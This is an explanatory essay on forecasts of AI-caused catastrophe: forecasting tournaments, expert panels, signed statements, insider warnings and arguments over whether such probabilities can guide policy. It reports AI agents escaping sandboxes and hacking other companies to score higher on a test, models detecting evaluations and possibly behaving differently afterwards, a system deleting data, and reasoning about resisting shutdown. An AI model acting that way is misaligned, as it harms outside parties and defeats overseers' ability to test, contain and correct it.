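The AI experts' estimates were roughly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100 and eight times for extinction. Neither extinction figure is directly comparable with the 5 percent median from AI Impacts, because the AI Impacts questions also covered permanent disempowerment and usually had no deadline.

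The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century at 4 percent, about twice their estimate for AI. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8 percent. Yet when the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risk, both gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI risk as underfunded. Their low estimates therefore don't show that they thought the danger could be ignored.

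Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI might use many means, from bioweapons to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about when very capable AI would arrive explained some, but not most, of the disagreement. In the survey after the tournament, participants gave their estimates again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

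Another argument for low estimates was that governments would regulate AI well enough to reduce the risk. This makes the superforecasters' figures awkward to cite against regulation, because a forecaster who said 0.38 percent might have expected good rules and would have given a higher figure without them. No one asked participants to forecast the risk if governments did nothing, so it's unclear how much this expectation affected their estimates.

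### How to reward a forecast about 2100

Organisers cannot wait until 2100 to score forecasts and award prizes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Those who predicted these forecasts most accurately got the best scores.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain how paying people for matching answers can encourage honest work. They imagine three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and who win money only if their answers match. If they know that at least one of them will research the question properly, and they expect anyone who does so to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do the research too. Otherwise, all three could write zero without thinking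 and collect the prize.

In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes. Both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive, which is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. However, the case for the method depends on careful research leading everyone to roughly the same answer, and people who have worked hard on AI risk still disagree widely.

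In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, which measures this skill, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24 percent, against 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. These figures don't by themselves show that the people best at forecasting events see little danger, because the score measures how well they predict other people's forecasts.

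But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, since both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the tournament's design paper, calls such measures a "silver standard" and warns that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions.

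### Why months of debate changed so few minds

Participants disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the start, according to Avital Morris, who wrote about its lessons with the institute. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two groups' views closer together.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts could also have arisen without bias, since someone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful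 systems would naturally make unremarkable forecasts about the next two years.

The format may also have been a problem. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Other commenters cited figures suggesting that the experts were an unusual group. About half dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many prioritize existential risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The experts' 3 percent estimate is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would say after months of debate.

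In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a more structured debate, called an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The institute reported that many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the debate. Because it chose people for their opposing views, neither group's median represents a wider population.

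The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5 percent.

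The sceptics and the concerned participants had similar expectations of the technology itself but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

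The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics considered even their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

If the sceptics are right about timing, governments probably have generations to learn before they need strict rules, but if the concerned group is right, a legislature that waits for the experts to agree may act too late, since little that happens by 2030 is likely to produce agreement. The study offers some support for rules that require testing. Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Somebody has to run the tests that would reveal those abilities.

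### What the 2025 accuracy check found

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

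Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The same wave of progress lay behind all four results, so the errors are not independent. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen, which they expected to become much cheaper than it did.

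The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are hardly enough reason to adopt their estimate of extinction risk as well. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, which is a reason to raise their own estimate. But when they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction rose to 1 percent, still well below the experts' figure.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give a regulator little reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

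More short-term questions will help only a little, because some forecasts are almost impossible to test. Superforecasters gave a 0.01 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and AI experts gave 0.35 percent. If 2030 passes without one, that will barely help show which group's forecast was better, because both thought that outcome more than 99 percent likely.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

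Forecasts from 2022 predate ChatGPT. To get newer ones, the institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this as an attempt to map the full range of views among experts and the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and because the institute returns to the same people, it can see when they change their minds. The experts are a broader group than those in the XPT. The 277 in one early round included computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and think-tank researchers.

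In its ninth round, in May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe of the same size as the XPT had, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

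| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2 percent estimate for the slow scenario is close to what superforecasters said in 2022, and the 10 percent estimate for the rapid scenario is close to what AI experts said.

The fivefold difference by 2100 does not measure what a law that slowed AI would achieve. As Karger and colleagues explain in their paper on reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths where mandates exist, because governments impose them during bad outbreaks. Worlds with slow and rapid AI progress could likewise differ in other ways that affect the risk. Rapid progress could also save lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports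 that in the next round, the median expert expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the slow one.

The panel's estimates were much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

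In 2022, superforecasters were the group least worried about extinction, but here they were the most worried. They evidently do not think AI is safe, but they doubt that its accidents and attacks will grow large enough to kill a substantial share of humanity.

Fifty deaths is close to the threshold in the California and New York laws, although the forecast's financial threshold is 100 times theirs. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Some of these events might not involve a frontier model, or might fall under the exclusion for lawful federal activity, so the 62 percent is not the chance of the kind of event those laws target.

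Some panellists doubted that a disaster would reach 10 percent of humanity because they assumed that smaller disasters would first lead governments to adopt protective rules. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### How the forecasts have moved

Panellists now expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they did in 2025. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, they again rated the impact they expected on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one as important as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

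The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, here meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who had given later dates than experts in 2022. Since these dates assume that AGI arrives, they imply roughly a 40 percent chance by mid-century.

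Short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Mathematics provides an even clearer case. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted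 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

The proof is consistent with a 60 percent forecast, but it came surprisingly early, about 14 months into a period of some 15 years. If the experts had spread their 60 percent evenly over that period, they would have given a proof by November 2026 about a 5 percent chance, and probably less if they expected AI to keep improving.

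Together with the Olympiad result, this is a good reason to give less weight to the panel's slow scenario and the 2 percent that goes with it. But it does not settle whether highly capable AI would cause a catastrophe. The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 already agreed that such AI was coming, yet their estimates of the danger differed more than a hundredfold.

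## Public statements and warnings from AI researchers

Some AI researchers have publicly warned of catastrophe under their own names. A signed statement shows that respected people are willing to hold this view openly, but unlike a survey, it can't be used to estimate how common the view is, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign. An insider's testimony may contain information that outsiders lack, such as how an unreleased model behaves. It may also be mistaken or self-serving, and outsiders often have no way to check.

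### What the signed statements ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority of the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI.

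The sentence includes no estimate of the probability of extinction and no policy proposal. People who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a fringe, but they do not show that the signers would support any particular law.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Hinton and Bengio.

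The other statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Many of the signers were ordinary members of the public, so the total is a poor measure of opinion among researchers.

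In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so signing did not commit anyone to slowing down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

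| Statement | Date | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | Hundreds of AI researchers and executives |
| AI Red Lines | September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | More than 200 prominent people |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Tens of thousands, including members of the public |
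| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies |

Signing one of these statements is poor evidence that a person supports another. Amodei signed both the 2023 sentence and *Pacing the Frontier*, yet he considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this view and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

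### Researchers who reject the extinction claim

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before starting his own company, AMI Labs. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blames this year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, which are isolated environments for testing software. On this view, the remedy is better security engineering.

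Poor security may well explain how OpenAI's agents got out in July, but not why they then attacked other companies for the sake of a test score, which is the part that matters for loss of control.

LeCun has also argued for years that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence requires, and that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate anyone. This year's proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the first argument somewhat, though mathematics requires little knowledge of the physical world. The usual reply to the second, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI might resist shutdown without wanting power for its own sake.

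In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy, but he also writes that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He complains that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. A legislator who agrees with Marcus could still support rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

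Credentials cannot settle the dispute over catastrophic AI risk, because researchers with similar credentials disagree. Geoffrey Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and Yoshua Bengio has said 20 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for closely related work, is not worried.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

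Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

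Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers current risks low. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

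Coxon and Hubinger are well placed to describe what their colleagues believe. Even Marcus accepts that Coxon can probably say what people at the two companies commonly think. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence may be even more useful to a regulator, because it concerns his own job and is unflattering to his employer.

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate deserves less weight. He offered it as a personal opinion, and although he may have seen unreleased models, no test of a model can show how likely extinction is. A high estimate is also unsurprising given his choice of career, as it was for the AI safety leaders in the February survey, so his figure adds little to what the surveys had shown.

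Marks's remark about seniority could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that Anthropic's founders and earliest employees joined because they were worried and have since become senior. People who work together also influence one another, so several warnings from one company are weaker evidence than the same number from unconnected sources.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said more specifically that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. If so, a model could behave well in a safety test and differently afterwards, which is a practical problem for regulators. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. Outsiders can judge this prediction about as well as he can, because it concerns incentives.

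Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon's warning therefore gives a government no reason to prefer one measure to another.

### The companies' proposals in November

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also argue that companies must keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: the limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

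Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always narrowed the next word down to ten equally likely options would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Developers can calculate it easily, but predicting text is a different skill from breaking into a power grid or deceiving a supervisor. Further training could make a model much better at either without lowering its perplexity. The measure also has no obvious human benchmark, since language models already predict text better than people do.

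Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those points, the proposal commits OpenAI to very little. It is useful mainly as evidence that the leaders of a top developer now publicly accept that capability itself may need limits. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, and Altman and Brockman explain their wish for shared rules by writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

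The same day, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster.

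Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

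### Whether the people who warn stand to gain

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power, which may attract investors. Strict rules may burden smaller competitors more than large ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to favor slower development. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture.

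A warning deserves more weight when giving it goes against the speaker's interests, because the speaker would then be less likely to give it if the danger were small. In an invented example, a chief executive would warn the public 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because alarm also helps the business. A listener who thought serious danger was 50 percent likely should raise that estimate only to 60 percent after hearing the warning. An employee who would lose money by speaking out would do so 30 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 5 percent of the time if it were not. The employee's warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

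Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he gave up money and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, so he was probably not trying to promote it. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes his warning but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

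Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic and presumably still benefits if the company does well. Even so, about ten weeks before it went public, he announced that it had no plan for its central safety problem, so his statement is unlikely to have been marketing.

The commercial explanation does not fit some others who warn about AI. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Altman and Amodei were also concerned before their companies existed, so their concern cannot have begun as advertising, though it may have become useful to the companies since. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

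Investors, at least, do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on news of the waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that Anthropic's promises did it serious financial harm.

OpenAI's political spending is a stronger reason for doubt. Fortune (2026) describes Brockman as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Fortune also reports that OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, while Anthropic spent $10 million to help him.

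This spending is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would welcome binding limits. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since executives can believe in a risk and still prefer not to be regulated. It also fits badly with the theory that OpenAI talks about catastrophe to win rules that would hurt its rivals, because a company with that plan would want its allies to support the sponsors of safety laws.

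People who dismiss the danger have interests too. LeCun runs an AI company, and strict rules could cost it money. This doesn't refute his arguments, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute Amodei's.

### How warnings persuade people

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to timing, because the public had since turned against data centres. Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him over Leike,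 and the alarm that followed, including lawmakers' calls for new rules, is not separate evidence of danger.

The Harvard study from March 2026 measured how one such warning changed its audience's views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

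The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. This overstates the change, because the ranges were wide and the average rose only from about 50 to 57 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
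| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. There were only ten experts, and two changed their minds, so the fall in the last row could easily be due to chance. The pattern does not show that the arguments were bad, because people who already knew them had less to learn from hearing them again.

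The study has no control group, and Soares, who co-wrote it, also gave the talk it tested. The poll was anonymous, but some attendees may still have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it. Newcomers may have changed their minds because they understood the arguments, or because a confident speaker impressed them. An equally good talk by a sceptic such as LeCun, given to a similar audience, would help separate these two explanations. If newcomers moved just as far in the other direction, their new estimates would mostly reflect which speaker they had heard last.

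## Whether expert probabilities can justify policy

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from almost zero to almost certain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue, without denying that AI could be dangerous, that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. Their objection concerns what a state needs before it restricts people, and it has six premises.

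1. A probability has to come from past frequencies, from a model of how the event would happen, or from somebody's judgment.
2. Nothing in the past resembles extinction through AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
3. Nobody has a tested model that would yield the probability.
4. Nobody can check how good a forecaster's judgment is on such a question.
5. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept.
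6. A number that rests on uncheckable judgment is not a reason of that kind.

If all six premises are true, a government should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. Premises 1 to 4 are about evidence, while 5 and 6 are about political legitimacy, so someone could think the numbers are guesses and still think a government may act on them.

### Past frequencies and models

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never one correct class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Choosing a class is harder for political events. They quote Philip Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been the first of its kind in 2015, though forecasters could also group it with failed negotiations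 or forced currency conversions. For extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Tokson denies the second premise. He breaks the event into parts and finds precedents for each. AI already beats people at chess and on many standardised tests. Existing systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all instead. Humans, the most capable species so far, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson argues that a forecaster can estimate the probability of each part from its precedents and multiply the results.

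The precedents show that no single step is far-fetched, but they don't supply a rate, because nobody knows what share of superintelligent systems would behave like the data sorter. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives a badly wrong estimate when the steps are connected. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage of the contest. Silver probably overlooked that a candidate strong enough to survive one stage is more likely to survive the next. Similarly, if AI is hard to align, it may also be hard to contain.

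Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. titotal extended that pattern to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously. The deadliest attack on record killed millions of times fewer people than extinction would, and if the trend bends slightly beyond the data, the estimate falls a thousandfold or more.

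Asteroids are the exception. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimate because the system is purely physical. But the future of AI depends on inventions and government decisions, and no one has a comparable model of either. The third premise seems correct, and Tokson does not really dispute it.

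### Judgment without a record

A forecaster who has no past frequencies or model to support a probability can still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting an alien landing, and that extinction from AI is about as different as an alien landing from the questions on which forecasters have built their records.

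Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate how poorly the Brier score detects errors in small probabilities. In their example, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take on the order of a hundred million.

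Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation reduces the number of questions needed to around 100,000 under either score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had only 172 questions, so the argument still holds.

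Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 percent and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of her range. titotal adds that estimates may be too high because people mistake a middling probability for a modest one. In titotal's hypothetical example, a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

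Some pressures also lower estimates of the risk, such as the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because, they argue, whoever wants to restrict people bears the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence that the true probability is low.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends forecasts of rare events against criticism from Narayanan and Kapoor. Her best example comes from Metaculus, the forecasting site where she works. In December 2021 the site asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Commentators contradicted one another for weeks, and one outlet ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on February 9. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February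 11, before Russia invaded on February 24.

A government can clearly learn something from a changing number that it would not learn from a pile of articles. But wars have many precedents, and this question had an answer within three months. Hickman also suggests tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress and trusting those people less. That would help identify good forecasters of AI progress, but it would do little to improve forecasts of extinction, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

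Her argument about language is stronger. People who refuse to give numbers still call risks "negligible" or "serious", and these words mean very different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers as well. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They think that figure is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

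### Reasons that people could accept

Philosophers call the fifth premise a requirement of public justification. A person who loses money or freedom because of a law should be able to understand the reason for it, even if she would have voted against it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would burden small companies and researchers, and the government would have to tell them that it was guarding against a speculative danger whose probability nobody could derive.

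Tokson replies that regulators have long acted without exact odds on problems such as climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms. He grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these. That weakens the comparison, because climate scientists have physical models and epidemiologists have records of past outbreaks. His examples show that regulation doesn't require precise odds, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still ask for some method behind the figure.

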